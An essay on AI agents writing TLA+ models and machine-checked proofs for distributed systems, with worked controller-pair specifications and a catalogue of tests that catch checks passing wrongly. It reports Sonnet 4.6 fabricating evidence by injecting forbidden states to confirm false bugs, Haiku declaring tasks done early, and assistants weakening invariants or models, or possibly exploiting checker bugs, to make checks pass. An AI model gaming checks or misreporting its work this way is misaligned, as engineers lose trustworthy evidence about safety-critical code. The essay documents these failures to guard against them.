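Specula found 62 bugs and the simpler agents found 2 or 3, but Specula also cost far more. Its average cost for each of the five systems ranged from $29 to $168, compared with $2 to $6 for Claude Code alone. Nobody tested how many bugs the simpler agents would find with the same budget. The official tools made little difference, which suggests that the agents already knew enough TLA+ but lacked a procedure for correcting their models against the code.

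The perfect benchmark score deserves less weight than the bugs. Eight of the nine people who wrote the Specula paper had also built SysMoBench, and they wrote the invariants for these five systems. Specula's methods also closely match the benchmark's scoring, since both use trace validation and invariants. The score is a poor predictor of bug finding. With Sonnet 4.6, Specula scored 93% but missed five-sixths of the bugs it found with Opus 4.8. The list of 62 bugs is also incomplete. The paper's main results include 82 bugs that Specula found in the same five systems, so the comparison either missed at least 20 of them or covered less of the code.

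With Sonnet 4.6, Specula found no bugs in MongoDB or in sofa-jraft, a Java version of Raft. With Opus, a stronger language model given the same instructions and tools, it found bugs in both. An engineer who saw only the Sonnet runs might have concluded that both systems were sound. Sonnet analysed the repositories less deeply and built less complete models of the systems. It also took slightly longer than Opus and cost about $59 per bug, compared with $16 for Opus. Haiku 4.5 often declared the task finished before completing it.

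Sonnet also faked evidence for six of the 39 false bugs it took to the replay stage. In each case it injected an illegal state into the running system, which the instructions forbid, and so produced the failure it was supposed to be testing for. For the other 33, it followed the instructions, failed to reproduce the bug and withdrew it. The team saw no such violations of the instructions with Opus 4.8. Anyone who receives a bug report from an agent like this should read the test before accepting the report, and check that an ordinary client or a realistic fault could cause every condition the test sets up.

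### Azure Storage and the Claude Agent SDK

Specula does by itself much of the work that an engineer still had to direct a year earlier. In May 2025, Cheng Huang described using GitHub Copilot to check a feature of Azure Storage, Microsoft's cloud storage service. OpenAI's o3 wrote an eight-step plan, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried it out. Huang's team gave the assistant only the feature's name and a directory, and it wrote a specification with more than ten invariants. The main invariant was exactly what the team expected.

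The team then noticed that the model left out etags, version labels that let a program detect that someone else has changed the data. After the assistant added them, TLC found a run in which the service deleted something while another operation was adding a reference. At the team's request, the assistant then read the revision history and found a lock that the model had also left out. After these corrections, the work exposed a real race that code reviews and extensive tests had missed. An old primary server could still carry out a deletion while the new primary was adding a reference. Both servers were acting as primary, much as in a violation of `NeverBothOn`.

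The work took only hours, but Huang had been writing TLA+ by hand for a decade. A less experienced team might not have noticed the missing etags or thought to ask about the revision history.

In a September 2026 post, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, described asking Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The model mostly used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and sometimes TLA+. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. According to Mészáros and colleagues, the post drew about a million views, and some readers concluded that anyone could now verify software with a prompt.

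Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, accept that the bugs were real but say the exercise doesn't answer the question "is this code correct?" They are right, because a proof covers only the formal model, and Claude wrote this one from its own reading of the code. Cherny's post is also weak evidence that the formal work was necessary, because it doesn't compare this approach with having the same language model simply review the code.

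### Whether a formal model helps to find bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles*, published in December 2026, tested four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs, in which software breaks its own rules without crashing, and concluded that the simplest worked best. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the researchers took 21 known bugs from the database SQLite and three libraries that compress data or decode images, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. In one round the model had to work out which invariant was broken, and in the other the researchers supplied the invariant.

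| Method | Bugs found without the invariant | Bugs found with it |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with help from the language model | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution driven by the language model | 0 | 2 confirmed |

Symbolic execution runs a program on unknown values and uses a solver to work out which inputs lead to which paths through the code. In its second round, the language model found 13 of the bugs by reading the code, but the symbolic execution tool confirmed only two.

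None of the four methods uses a model checker, and the scoring rule suits bugs that don't depend on timing. A bug counted as found if the language model submitted an input that gave different results in the old code and the fixed code. A race condition may give different results for the same input even in the same code, so this rule can hardly measure whether the model found one. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether TLA+ helps with distributed software.

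Stating the invariant helped find bugs even though no tool checked it. Code review found almost twice as many bugs with the invariant as without it, and informal proof with the invariant found them all. Some of the benefit of formal modelling may also come from making the assistant write down what the code is supposed to guarantee. The 49 bugs that Specula found before running TLC fit this explanation, and some of Cherny's 16 may too.

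Just telling an agent to use formal methods doesn't seem to achieve even this. For *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, danluu had agents using GPT-5.6 Sol write software for the Zstd compression format with 26 different instructions, including "use TLA+" and "use Lean 4". Each instruction was tested 80 times at each of two effort levels. No instruction did dramatically better than the rest, and agents given no extra instruction did well above average. The agents told to use formal methods mostly proved properties that didn't matter. Compression again involves little concurrency, but the result is consistent with the Specula comparison, where the TLA+ tools made a difference of one bug.

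However, Category Labs, which is verifying its implementation of the Monad blockchain, reports that a proof about its C++ code exposed undefined behaviour (an operation whose result the language doesn't specify) that an ordinary review by Claude had missed. This is the company's account of its own work, and it concerns proofs about code rather than model checking.

Specula's comparison doesn't settle the matter either, because the simpler agents also wrote TLA+ models. A better experiment, which nobody seems to have run, would use concurrent systems with known bugs and give two agents the same budget and the same written invariants. One would build and check a model, and the other would only read the code and write tests. I expect model checking to do better on bugs that need a long and unlikely sequence of events, since TLC tries orders that a reader wouldn't think of.

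### Finding a bug and showing there is none

An engineer looking for bugs wants to find a harmful run that the code can produce. TLC searches the runs that the model permits for ones that break a property, and replay then tests whether the code can produce them. If it can, the bug is real, even if the rest of the model is wrong. Huang's first model lacked two of the mechanisms that protect the data, but the work still led to the discovery of a real race condition.

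Assurance requires that no run is in both C and B. A search of M supports this only under much stronger conditions:

- M contains every harmful run that the code can produce.
- TLC has searched all of M.
- The properties rule out every run in B.

Each condition must hold in every run, so no single replay can establish it. If a model excludes behavior that the real system allows, as Claude's model of ZooKeeper did, TLC may report no error, which leaves no error trace to replay.

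Specula was built to find bugs, and several of its best features make it unsuitable for showing that a system has none. Its scenario models deliberately leave out some behaviour. Its exhaustive search stops at a chosen depth, and its random runs only sample the behaviour beyond it. Its invariants come mainly from the code and its history, so they may omit a danger that the developers never considered. The Specula team acknowledges that undetected differences between a model and the code can hide bugs.

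Some harms also fall outside B because TLA+ can't express them directly. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) gives two examples, a limit on the 95th-percentile response time and a claim that some outcome remains possible. A plant might need the second if its operators must be able to reach a safe shutdown from any state. Wayne describes ways to imitate some such properties with extra variables, but an agent has to know that a property matters before it can use these techniques.

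An ordinary software company can accept all of this, because it can fix each confirmed bug, and $57 is a low price for a chance to find one. Specula is worth running for a railway or a refinery for the same reason. But if it finds nothing, the engineers have learned only that this agent found nothing with this language model and these scenarios, so they can't cite the result as evidence that the two controllers will never both be on.

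Claims that a kind of bug is absent usually have a much narrower scope. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes Claude's proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These proofs cover only single-threaded code, as Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) points out, so they don't rule out failures caused by several machines acting at once.

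Antithesis tried to get closer to assurance for two Raft libraries that Specula had also checked, etcd's and HashiCorp's. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the TLA+ models from the code. The engineers reviewed the safety properties by hand and told Claude which features to include and which scenarios to check. They then alternated between model checking, tests of the real code and attempts at a proof. Each method exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the model, and the engineers kept fixing both until the proof succeeded and every recorded test run fitted the model. Their result covers only the features they chose to model in the two designs, with the fixes in place.

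## Moving from bounded checks to proofs

TLC can check only instances of limited size, so larger ones always remain unchecked. A proof can cover every number of servers and every length of run. Few engineers used to consider writing one, because a proof about a realistic protocol took specialists months or years. During 2026, language models sharply reduced the effort required.

### Inductive invariants

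Most proofs that something bad never happens rest on an inductive invariant. Let `P` be the property the engineer wants, such as `NeverBothOn`. A formula `Ind` proves `P` if it meets three conditions:

1. `Ind` is true in every starting state: `Init => Ind`.
2. Every permitted step preserves it: `Ind /\ [Next]_vars => Ind'`.
3. It implies the property: `Ind => P`.

The arrow `=>` means "if the left side is true, so is the right", and `[Next]_vars` means a step that either follows `Next` or changes nothing. The first condition ensures that `Ind` is true at the start, and the second ensures that it stays true after each step. `Ind` is therefore true in every state the system reaches, and the third condition implies that `P` is too.

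The second condition has to hold for a single step from any state that satisfies `Ind`, including states that no run can reach. The argument therefore requires no search for reachable states, and the length of the run doesn't matter. However, a property can be true in every reachable state and still fail the second condition.

### A lease for the controller pair

The original controller pair violates `NeverBothOn`, so no proof of it exists. A corrected design can borrow the lease from the revised algorithm of Johansson and colleagues. The network switch now records who holds the controlling role, and a variable `lease` replaces `link`:

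```
vars == <<p, b, lease>>
Init == p = "on" /\ b = "off" /\ lease = "primary"

PrimaryStops ==
  /\ p = "on"
  /\ p' = "off"
  /\ UNCHANGED <<b, lease>>

PrimaryResumes ==
  /\ p = "off" /\ lease = "primary"
  /\ p' = "on"
  /\ UNCHANGED <<b, lease>>

LeaseExpires ==
  /\ lease = "primary" /\ p = "off"
  /\ lease' = "free"
  /\ UNCHANGED <<p, b>>

BackupTakesOver ==
  /\ lease = "free"
  /\ b' = "on" /\ lease' = "backup"
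  /\ UNCHANGED p

Next == PrimaryStops \/ PrimaryResumes
        \/ LeaseExpires \/ BackupTakesOver
```

The primary stops when it crashes or can't renew its lease, and it may resume only while the switch still records it as the leaseholder. `LeaseExpires` requires the primary to be off, although the switch can't observe that. This condition encodes the timing assumption that the primary always shuts itself down before its lease runs out. `PrimaryResumes` also assumes that the primary checks with the switch and turns on in a single step. A proof relies on both assumptions, so somebody has to justify them from the clocks and the hardware.

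The three variables give 12 states, of which four are reachable. None of those four has both controllers on, so `NeverBothOn` is an invariant of this design, but it isn't inductive. Making it inductive takes two additions. Each state in the table has the form (p, b, lease).

| Candidate | Conceivable states it allows | A step that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| `NeverBothOn` | 9 | From (on, off, free), the backup takes over |
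| The same, and if the primary is on, it holds the lease | 7 | From (off, on, primary), the primary resumes |
| The same, and if the backup is on, it holds the lease | 5 | None |

No run reaches (on, off, free) or (off, on, primary). Researchers call such a state a counterexample to induction. It doesn't show that the design is wrong, only that the formula leaves out part of the reason why the design is right. Here the reason is that a controller runs only while the switch records the role as its own. Once the formula includes this, `NeverBothOn` itself becomes redundant:

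```
RoleMatchesLease ==
  /\ (p = "on" => lease = "primary")
  /\ (b = "on" => lease = "backup")
```

The check by hand is short. At the start, the primary is on and holds the lease, and the backup is off. Each step then preserves the formula:

- `PrimaryStops` turns the primary off, which makes the first line true whatever the lease is. The second line is unaffected.
- `PrimaryResumes` happens only when the lease is the primary's, so the first line stays true. The backup and the lease don't change.
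- `LeaseExpires` happens only when the primary is off and holds the lease. By the second line, the backup must be off too, so nobody is running when the lease becomes free.
- `BackupTakesOver` happens only when the lease is free. By the first line, the primary must be off. The backup then comes on and receives the lease in the same step.

The third condition holds because both controllers could be on only if `lease` had two values at once, which is impossible. One of the five states that the formula allows, (off, off, backup), is unreachable, but allowing it is harmless because no step from it leads to an unsafe state.

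TLC can help find an inductive invariant. The engineer lists each variable's possible values, then has TLC start from every state that satisfies the candidate, instead of from `Init`, and check the candidate as an invariant. If the candidate isn't inductive, TLC reports a violation after one step. This only works for small instances, but it rejects most bad candidates before anyone tries to prove them.

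With 12 states, a complete TLC search is as conclusive as the proof. The difference appears when the number of controllers is open. If `on[c]` records whether controller `c` is running, the invariant becomes:

```
\A c \in Controllers : on[c] => lease = c
```

This means that every controller in the set that is on holds the lease. The four arguments above still work because none of them depends on the number of controllers. TLC would need a separate run for each number of controllers and could never finish them all.

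An inductive invariant proves only safety properties. Proving `PlantIsRun` requires a different argument, in which fairness guarantees that each step eventually happens. If the primary stops and stays off, the lease must eventually expire, and the backup must then eventually take it. The corrected design satisfies `PlantIsRun` if `LeaseExpires` and `BackupTakesOver` both have weak fairness. This condition assumes that the backup can always reach the switch.

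### Twelve parts for Raft

A realistic protocol needs a much longer invariant. *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs* (2026) concerns an abstract version of Raft whose inductive invariant has 12 parts, including State Machine Safety and the rule of one leader per election period. An earlier research project had produced this invariant, but TLAPS couldn't verify it automatically. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary protocol preserves an arbitrary formula, so a person had to break each argument into steps small enough for TLAPS.

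Claude Opus 4.6 did this part of the work, given the invariant, brief instructions for running TLAPS, and a request to prove the parts one by one. The parts for which the post gives a number of attempts took between two and nine. Each part took at most about 40 minutes, with little or no human help. The file grew from 296 lines to about 1,720. The same work had previously taken a very capable master's or doctoral student months.

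The experiment tested only half of the problem, because Claude didn't have to find the invariant, a task that several doctoral theses have addressed. Raft is also among the best documented protocols, and the training data probably included published proofs of it in other languages. The summary table lists the first condition, that the starting states satisfy the invariant, as "N/A". This condition is usually trivial, but an engineer who relied on the proof would want to see it checked.

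### Why a hallucinated proof fails

A language model can write a proof step that looks convincing but doesn't follow. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), such a step only wastes time, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof. It accepts each inference only if it matches one of a few fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how plausible it looks. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects anything the model makes up, and the model has to try again.

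The kernel gives no such protection against a wrong theorem. If an assistant claimed that `NeverBothOn` was inductive by itself, a checker would reject the step in which the backup takes over. But if the assistant had mistyped the property as `~(p = "on" /\ b = "up")`, a checker would accept its proof, even for the dangerous version of the design. The variable `b` never has the value "up", so the formula is true in every reachable state of any version. Such mistakes also occur in practice. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October did not state the theorem their paper claimed.

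Mathematicians have a partial remedy for proofs that are too long to review. In 2026, Claude wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic supports it with three checks that don't require reading it. Lean accepted the proof, the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a program called a comparator confirmed that its theorem matches the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. The last check works because other people had already written the statement. A new signalling protocol has no such independent statement, so the engineers have to write one themselves and keep it, along with every definition it uses, in a file that the assistant can't edit. They should also search the proof for assumptions the assistant added and steps it marked as omitted.

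Opinions differ on how far to trust the proof checker itself. Kleppmann calls it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past one, but Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider the possibility that a language model has exploited a bug in the kernel. An assistant that submits thousands of attempts is searching for anything the checker will accept, so it is more likely to exploit a flaw that no human author would stumble on. Independent checkers reduce this risk because an invalid proof would have to exploit a flaw in each of them. According to Novaknown, Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed six independent checkers.

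Relying on a proof checked by TLAPS requires trusting more software than relying on one checked by Lean's kernel. TLAPS divides a proof into small claims, called obligations, and passes many of them to SMT solvers, which are large programs that decide logical formulas automatically. It normally accepts a solver's answer without a proof that a kernel could recheck. The table for the Raft experiment lists 1,642 of the 2,559 obligations as proved by SMT solvers. Errors in mature solvers are rare, and a wrong definition is far more likely to make a proof worthless.

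### What proofs used to cost

The usual example of a verified system is seL4, an operating system kernel. Kleppmann reports that, as of 2009, it had 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. This comes to 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code.

Two projects of the mid-2010s did the same for distributed systems. Verdi, from the University of Washington, produced the first verified implementation of Raft, in about 54,000 lines of Coq and OCaml. IronFleet, from Microsoft Research, verified two systems in about 3.7 person-years. One of them, with about 34,000 lines of Dafny and C#, is built on Paxos, an older protocol for the same purpose as Raft. Both teams proved their theorems about the program itself, not only about a model, and IronFleet's proofs include liveness. Researchers later found bugs in parts that the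 teams had assumed to be correct. Both teams also had to write their systems from scratch in languages suited to proof, so neither method could be used on software already in operation, such as an existing etcd deployment.

Kleppmann's December 2025 forecast is based on these costs. For most systems, bugs are expected to cost less than proving their absence, partly because users suffer from the bugs while developers pay for the proof. Even engineers of medical devices and aircraft rarely used formal verification. Assistants could change this by making proofs cheap, and Kleppmann expected formal verification to enter the mainstream. The difficulty would then be writing the right specification, which is still far less work than writing a proof.

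The forecast about cost has held up well. When Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described an assistant that could complete many complex proof steps but needed a person as its "project manager". By late 2026, agents had completed the Fermat proof in 11 days with only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to prove next. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. The agents succeeded once they shared a map of all the theorem statements and their dependencies. The same kind of organisation would probably help with a large protocol proof, because many parts of its invariant also depend on one another.

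### Proofs for two production Raft libraries

Antithesis's November 2026 work is the most relevant to distributed software because it concerns libraries that companies already use. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the models, and people reviewed the properties. Lim had already reported that implementations of Raft have bugs despite the protocol's proof, so Rohan Padhye and Hillel Wayne set out to prove properties of the designs that etcd's and HashiCorp's libraries actually use.

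The final proofs establish Raft's main guarantees for both designs. These include State Machine Safety, the rule of one leader per election period, and Leader Completeness, which requires every later leader to have each committed entry. The proofs cover these extensions of the basic protocol:

| Feature | What it does | Modelled for |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-votes | A server asks whether it could win before it starts an election | Both |
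| Snapshots | A summary replaces old log entries | Both |
| Leadership transfers | A leader hands over deliberately | Both |
| Read indexes | The leader answers reads without adding them to the log | etcd |
| Asynchronous storage writes | The server goes on working while the disk writes | etcd |
| Membership changes | Operators add or remove servers | etcd |

The last row matters to anyone who runs HashiCorp's library, because operators change a cluster's membership whenever they replace a failed machine, and these changes are a known source of errors. The ScyllaDB bug that Specula found, for example, arose when a server lost its vote. For etcd, the proof covers membership changes even though etcd deliberately handles them differently from the Raft paper.

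All the properties named above are safety properties, so they would hold even in a cluster that never elected a leader. The stalled-disk bug that Specula found in HashiCorp's library violates none of them. A plant that depended on such a cluster would need a separate argument that the cluster recovers.

The engineers alternated proof attempts with model checking and tests, since a failed proof is hard to interpret by itself. When the prover can't show that a step preserves the invariant, the invariant may be too weak (as `NeverBothOn` was), the model may permit something the code can't do, or the design may have a bug. If a TLC search reaches the bad state from a valid starting state, that rules out a weak invariant as the cause, and a test can then show whether the code reaches the same state. The engineers also had to make one refinement themselves. Antithesis has published both formalizations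 for open review.

They also needed new models. The etcd project's own TLA+ model is out of date, and both it and Specula's models of the two libraries are meant for trace validation. A model that has to match logs line by line keeps many details that are irrelevant to the property, and each detail that can change adds a case to the proof. The public leaderboard of TLAPS-Bench supports this. On 20 November 2026, it showed no solutions to the tasks based on Specula's models of these libraries. So the proofs show what a frontier language model can do with expert guidance and a model built for proof, but not that an assistant can prove the property for whatever model a team already has.

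### Proofs about compiled programs

Other projects have removed the gap between model and code, but for a simpler kind of program. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. They started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, each of which feeds arbitrary input to one entry point and checks for a crash. The team turned the expected outcome into a theorem about the compiled test program, and Claude had to prove that the outcome holds for every input.

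EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the scope:

- The theorems concern 239 entry points, not everything the libraries can do.
- They state that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
- They cover every input under 64 MB.
- The programs are single-threaded and compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor. They run with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of Linux.

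The limit on input size is less likely to exclude a bug than the bounds of a typical TLC run. A parser bug that appears only with more than 64 MB of input is possible but unusual, whereas a distributed protocol can easily have a bug that appears only with one more server or one more crash than TLC tried.

Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, which total 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). The Russian news site OpenNET reports that a program of 18,000 instructions typically needed 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction (*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). That is more proof per instruction than seL4 needed per line of C, yet the whole project took a few weeks. Attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed,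 including a buffer overflow in the widely used XML library libexpat. Claude failed to prove some theorems, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications of these too.

Google DeepMind did something similar for Signal, the encrypted messaging app. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that agents called AlphaProof Code wrote over three million lines of Lean about Signal's core cryptographic protections, down to the machine instructions. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the total at about 6.5 million. The theorems cover a small test program that sets up two-person conversations and exchanges messages, so they leave out much of Signal's library. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a first proof of this kind for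 x86, the processor family in most servers. x86 instructions are harder to model than RISC-V's, and human experts guided the language models.

All three projects work on compiled programs so that there is less to trust. A proof about source code may not hold for the compiled program if the compiler makes a mistake. Source-level proofs also need a mathematical description of each programming language, while compiled programs from any language can share one description of the processor. Keles agrees that this helps but considers it a small part of the problem, because the descriptions of the processor and of Linux are still large and people have to validate them.

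For the controller pair, such a proof could show that no malformed message can crash the primary's control program. It couldn't show that the backup stays off while the primary is running, because neither Anthropic's proofs nor DeepMind's cover concurrent programs. In late 2026, engineers can get a proof about the real code of one sequential program, or a proof about a model of several machines. Verdi and IronFleet connected the two kinds of proof for systems written for that purpose, but nobody seems to have done so for existing distributed software.

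### What remains for TLC

In *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, Helwer (2026) asks why anyone would keep using TLC if proofs become cheap. Engineers used to choose between a proof, which gave certainty for a large effort, and model checking, which gave perhaps 80% of the confidence for 20% of the effort. Theorems about systems need many tedious steps but little deep mathematics, so they suit the provers that appeared in the summer of 2026. An engineer can now pay for a decent chance of getting a proof, and although nobody can follow the proof, this hardly matters if the proof checker is sound.

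Helwer adds that searching states one by one has been technically obsolete since the mid-1990s. Symbolic model checkers, which represent sets of states as formulas, can handle far larger systems. TLC has stayed in use because engineers understand it well enough to estimate how many states a change will add, whereas a symbolic checker may go from answering in under a second to giving no answer after a small edit. Helwer doesn't expect this advantage to be enough to keep TLC in use.

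That would leave two jobs for a finite-state checker, generating tests for the real program and checking its logs, and Helwer finds both very laborious to add to existing software. Helwer predicts a split between proofs of the design and deterministic simulation, in which a test controls everything that could vary between runs so it can repeat any failure exactly. TLA+ can supply the permitted steps and the invariants for such a test. The test must also be able to steer the real system and save and restore its state, all without changing the system's code. Antithesis sells a product for this, but no complete open-source equivalent exists. Products of this type also run everything on one processor core, so they miss failures that occur only when several cores run at the same time.

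Helwer is probably right that a clean TLC run will count for less once proofs are practical, but the argument leaves out TLC's use in finding errors. For the controller pair, TLC showed that the first design was wrong. An assistant could have tried to prove `NeverBothOn` for that design indefinitely, and its failures would have looked the same whether the property was false, the invariant was too weak or the assistant wasn't good enough. TLC shows that the property is false with a two-step counterexample that a plant engineer can follow. Keles similarly argues that a person can examine a bug report from a test, whereas a proof covers all cases and one mistake in a definition can undermine it.

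This argument supports searching for counterexamples more than it supports using TLC in particular. Apalache also finds them, and so does an assistant that only reads the code, as Specula's agent did for 49 bugs. However a counterexample is found, replaying it against the model with a tool settles whether the model permits it.

The other reason to keep a checker is that the software keeps changing. *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs* favors finite-state checking for practical engineering, despite its own success with Raft, because engineers can automate a search more easily and repeat it after every modification. If a change broke all twelve parts, fixing them could take eight hours of an assistant's time, at up to 40 minutes each. Most changes would break only a few, and faster language models will reduce the time. But a team that merges 16 sets of changes a week, as CCF's does, also needs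 to find out when a change is wrong, and in that case there is no proof to find. Tolmach and Klaus also consider a formal model useful before anyone has proved anything about it, as a reference for fuzzing and regression tests.

The checks that take the least effort should come first. TLC should start by searching a small instance, because most early designs are wrong and it finds the errors within minutes. It can then test candidate invariants from arbitrary states, and only those that survive are worth trying to prove. Whether to attempt a proof also depends on the system. A proof adds almost nothing for a plant with exactly two controllers and a finite model once TLC has searched every state, but only a proof can cover a system to which operators may add any number of machines.

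## How a passing check can be wrong, and tests that expose it

TLC prints a run that an engineer can examine when it finds a violation. Otherwise, it prints a short message and a count of states, and the message is the same whether the design is sound or the check tested nothing. More than half of the TLA+-Bench passes that Bisharat and colleagues examined checked nothing about behaviour. Such errors can enter through any of the artefacts, and different tests expose them.

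| Artefact | How it can pass wrongly | A test that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | It leaves out the dangerous case | Put a known bug back and expect a violation |
| Model | A step is missing, or a component acts on information it can't have | Check that every step occurs, and what each one reads and changes |
| Bounds | The instance is too small for the failure | Add a second of everything |
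| Fault assumptions | A fault never happens, or never ends | Claim that it can't happen and expect a violation |
| Link to the code | The comparison accepts any log | Corrupt a log and expect a rejection |
| Theorem statement | Its assumptions contradict each other | Find one case that satisfies them all |

Most of these tests deliberately break the thing being checked and then rerun the check. If the check still passes, its earlier pass was no evidence that the thing was correct.

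### Three ways to make the controller pair pass

In the original controller pair, the backup takes over when the heartbeats stop, and TLC finds both controllers on after two steps. Each of these edits removes that report and leaves the plant as dangerous as before:

```
\* Version 1: the backup acts on the primary's true state
BackupTakesOver ==
  /\ b = "off" /\ p = "off"
  /\ b' = "on"
  /\ UNCHANGED <<p, link>>

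\* Version 2: the takeover is missing from the list of steps
Next == LinkFails \/ PrimaryCrashes

\* Version 3: the invariant excludes a failed link
NeverBothOn == link = "up" => ~(p = "on" /\ b = "on")
```

With the deadlock check turned off, all three versions pass. Version 1 has six reachable states, because the backup comes on only when the primary is off. Version 2 has four, because the backup never comes on. Version 3 has the same seven states as the original, including (on, on, down), but the invariant no longer applies when the link is down. An assistant could give a plausible reason for any of these edits, for example that the invariant "only makes sense while the controllers are connected".

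The liveness property, `PlantIsRun`, doesn't expose them either. It passes for all three under `FairSpec`, even version 2, where nothing ever replaces a crashed primary. It passes because of the fairness assumption. After any fault, the takeover's conditions stay true forever, so `WF_vars(BackupTakesOver)` requires a takeover. But `Next` no longer allows that step, so no run with a fault can meet the requirement, and TLC ignores all such runs. The only run left is one in which nothing happens and the primary stays on.

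An engineer can detect this by asking TLC to check something false. The formula `[]<>(p = "on")` means that the primary always comes back, which isn't true of a primary that can crash permanently. TLC should find a counterexample, but for version 2 it finds none. The deadlock check also exposes the problem in version 2 if the engineer left it on and added a self-loop only at (off, on, down). TLC then stops at (off, off, down), where both faults have happened and no step is possible.

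### Whether every step and fault occurs

TLC can print a coverage report, which counts how often each step occurred and how many new states it led to. A count of zero means the step's conditions are never all true. The report covers only the steps in `Next`, so for version 2 it would list two steps, both with nonzero counts. To find a missing step, someone has to compare the report with a list of the steps in the design.

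A reachability check tests whether the system can reach a given state, rather than whether it can take a given step. To test whether the backup can come on, for example, the engineer writes the invariant `b = "off"`, meaning that the backup is always off, and expects TLC to report a violation. TLC reports one for the original pair after two steps. It reports no error for version 2, which means that the backup can never come on.

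The same method works for faults. `link = "up"` should fail as an invariant, and if an assistant has quietly deleted `LinkFails`, it will pass. Recovery needs a property about steps:

```
FailedLinkStaysFailed == [][link = "down" => link' = "down"]_vars
```

This property passes for the original pair because nothing in that model repairs a link. A plant engineer who reads its name can object immediately, because a temporary loss of heartbeats was one of the cases that broke the real industrial algorithm.

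Coverage and reachability checks show that something can happen, but not that it happens in every situation where it should. In Claude's model of ZooKeeper's leader election, the step that handles messages would have counted as covered, although it could never handle a message from a later round. A reachability check for whether a server in round 1 can accept a message from round 2 would have caught the error, but whoever writes that check has to know that servers accept messages from later rounds.

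### What one component can see and do

Version 1 survives all of these tests, because each of its steps and faults occurs and the backup can come on. Its takeover rule is the one that nobody could build, because the backup treats differently two situations that look the same to it. TLC can check for this before it begins its search:

```
Beat(pp, ll)        == pp = "on" /\ ll = "up"
MayTakeOver(pp, ll) == pp = "off"

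ASSUME \A p1, p2 \in {"on", "off"}, l1, l2 \in {"up", "down"} :
  Beat(p1, l1) = Beat(p2, l2)
    => MayTakeOver(p1, l1) = MayTakeOver(p2, l2)
```

The assumption is that the backup must have the same permission in any two situations that give the same heartbeat signal. TLC reports that this is false for version 1. The original condition, `pp = "off" \/ ll = "down"`, satisfies the assumption because it is true exactly when no heartbeat arrives.

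A similar error can hide in what a step changes. Suppose an assistant repairs the original pair with a lease, but without a network switch to keep the record. The primary may run only for a fixed period after its last renewal, and the backup may take over once that period has ended. A new variable, `lease`, starts as "held":

```
LeaseExpires ==
  /\ lease = "held"
  /\ (link = "down" \/ p = "off")
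  /\ lease' = "expired"
  /\ p' = "off"
  /\ UNCHANGED <<b, link>>

BackupTakesOver ==
  /\ b = "off" /\ lease = "expired"
  /\ b' = "on"
  /\ UNCHANGED <<p, link, lease>>
```

The two faults leave `lease` unchanged. TLC finds eight reachable states, and the original `NeverBothOn` holds in all of them. It holds because `LeaseExpires` also turns the primary off, as if the primary shut down at the very instant its time ran out. In a real plant, the period ends, the primary's software notices, and only then does it release the equipment. A closer model removes `p' = "off"` from `LeaseExpires`, leaves `p` unchanged there, and gives the primary a step of its own:

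```
PrimaryShutsDown ==
  /\ p = "on" /\ lease = "expired"
  /\ p' = "off"
  /\ UNCHANGED <<b, link, lease>>
```

The check now fails after three steps: the link fails, the lease expires, and the backup takes over before the primary has shut down. This model has ten reachable states. In the two extra states, the lease has expired but the primary is still on, and the backup is either off or on.

A fairness assumption on `PrimaryShutsDown` wouldn't help, because it guarantees only that the primary eventually stops. The design needs a time margin. For example, the primary could stop itself after 300 milliseconds without a renewal, while the backup waits 400. The extra 100 milliseconds have to cover the shutdown and any difference between the two clocks, and somebody has to measure both.

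Engineers can catch the merged step by requiring each step to be one event, or one component's reaction to what it has observed. A script can list the variables that each step reads and changes, and an engineer can compare the list with the equipment. Some exceptions are legitimate, such as the merged leader election in the ZooKeeper work of Ouyang's team, but engineers should give a reason for each one.

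### Putting a known bug back

A team can also reintroduce a known bug and see whether TLC finds it. For the controller pair, this means changing the takeover condition back to "the heartbeats have stopped". The table shows which tests expose each faulty version.

| Test | Backup reads `p` | No takeover step | Invariant excludes a failed link | Lease and shutdown in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
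| Every step in the design occurs | Missed | Exposed | Missed | Missed |
| The backup can come on | Missed | Exposed | Missed | Missed |
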